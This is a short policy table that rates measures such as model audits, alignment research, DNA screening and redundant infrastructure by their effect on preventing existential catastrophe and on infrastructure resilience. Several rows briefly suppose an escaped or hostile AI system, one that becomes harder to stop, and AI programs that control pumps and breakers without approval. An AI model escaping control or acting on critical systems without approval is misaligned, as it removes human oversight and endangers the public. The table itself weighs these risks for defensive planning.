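The marks in this table are judgements about likely effects. Early access for defenders counts as helping both aims only if the restriction is short and defenders use the time.

| Measure | Preventing existential catastrophe | Resilient infrastructure | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual controls, printed records and stored food | People can survive a shutdown | Services continue in any outage | Helps both |
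| Audits of advanced models and reports of incidents | Dangerous behaviour comes to light sooner | Operators learn of new kinds of attack | Helps both |
| Money for maintainers to repair and test software | An escaped AI system has fewer ways in | Criminals have fewer ways in | Helps both |
| Early access for defenders before general release | Fewer people can misuse the model at first | Operators can repair flaws before attackers find them | Helps both |
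| Research on alignment | AI systems are less likely to turn hostile | Little direct effect | Helps one |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Engineered pandemics become harder to start | Little direct effect | Helps one |
| A second pump controller of a different design | Little direct effect | Fewer faults stop the water supply | Helps one |
| Permanent licensing of developers and bans on open models | Governments have fewer developers to watch | Operators share suppliers and their flaws | Helps one at the other's cost |
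| Open release of the most capable models | More people could lose control of a system | Small utilities and outside researchers get better tools | Helps one at the other's cost |
| Extra data centres and network routes | A dangerous AI system becomes harder to stop | Fewer faults interrupt services | Helps one at the other's cost |
| AI programs that can control pumps and breakers without approval | A hostile system could seize more | Faster response to attacks, with a new dependency | Helps one at the other's cost |
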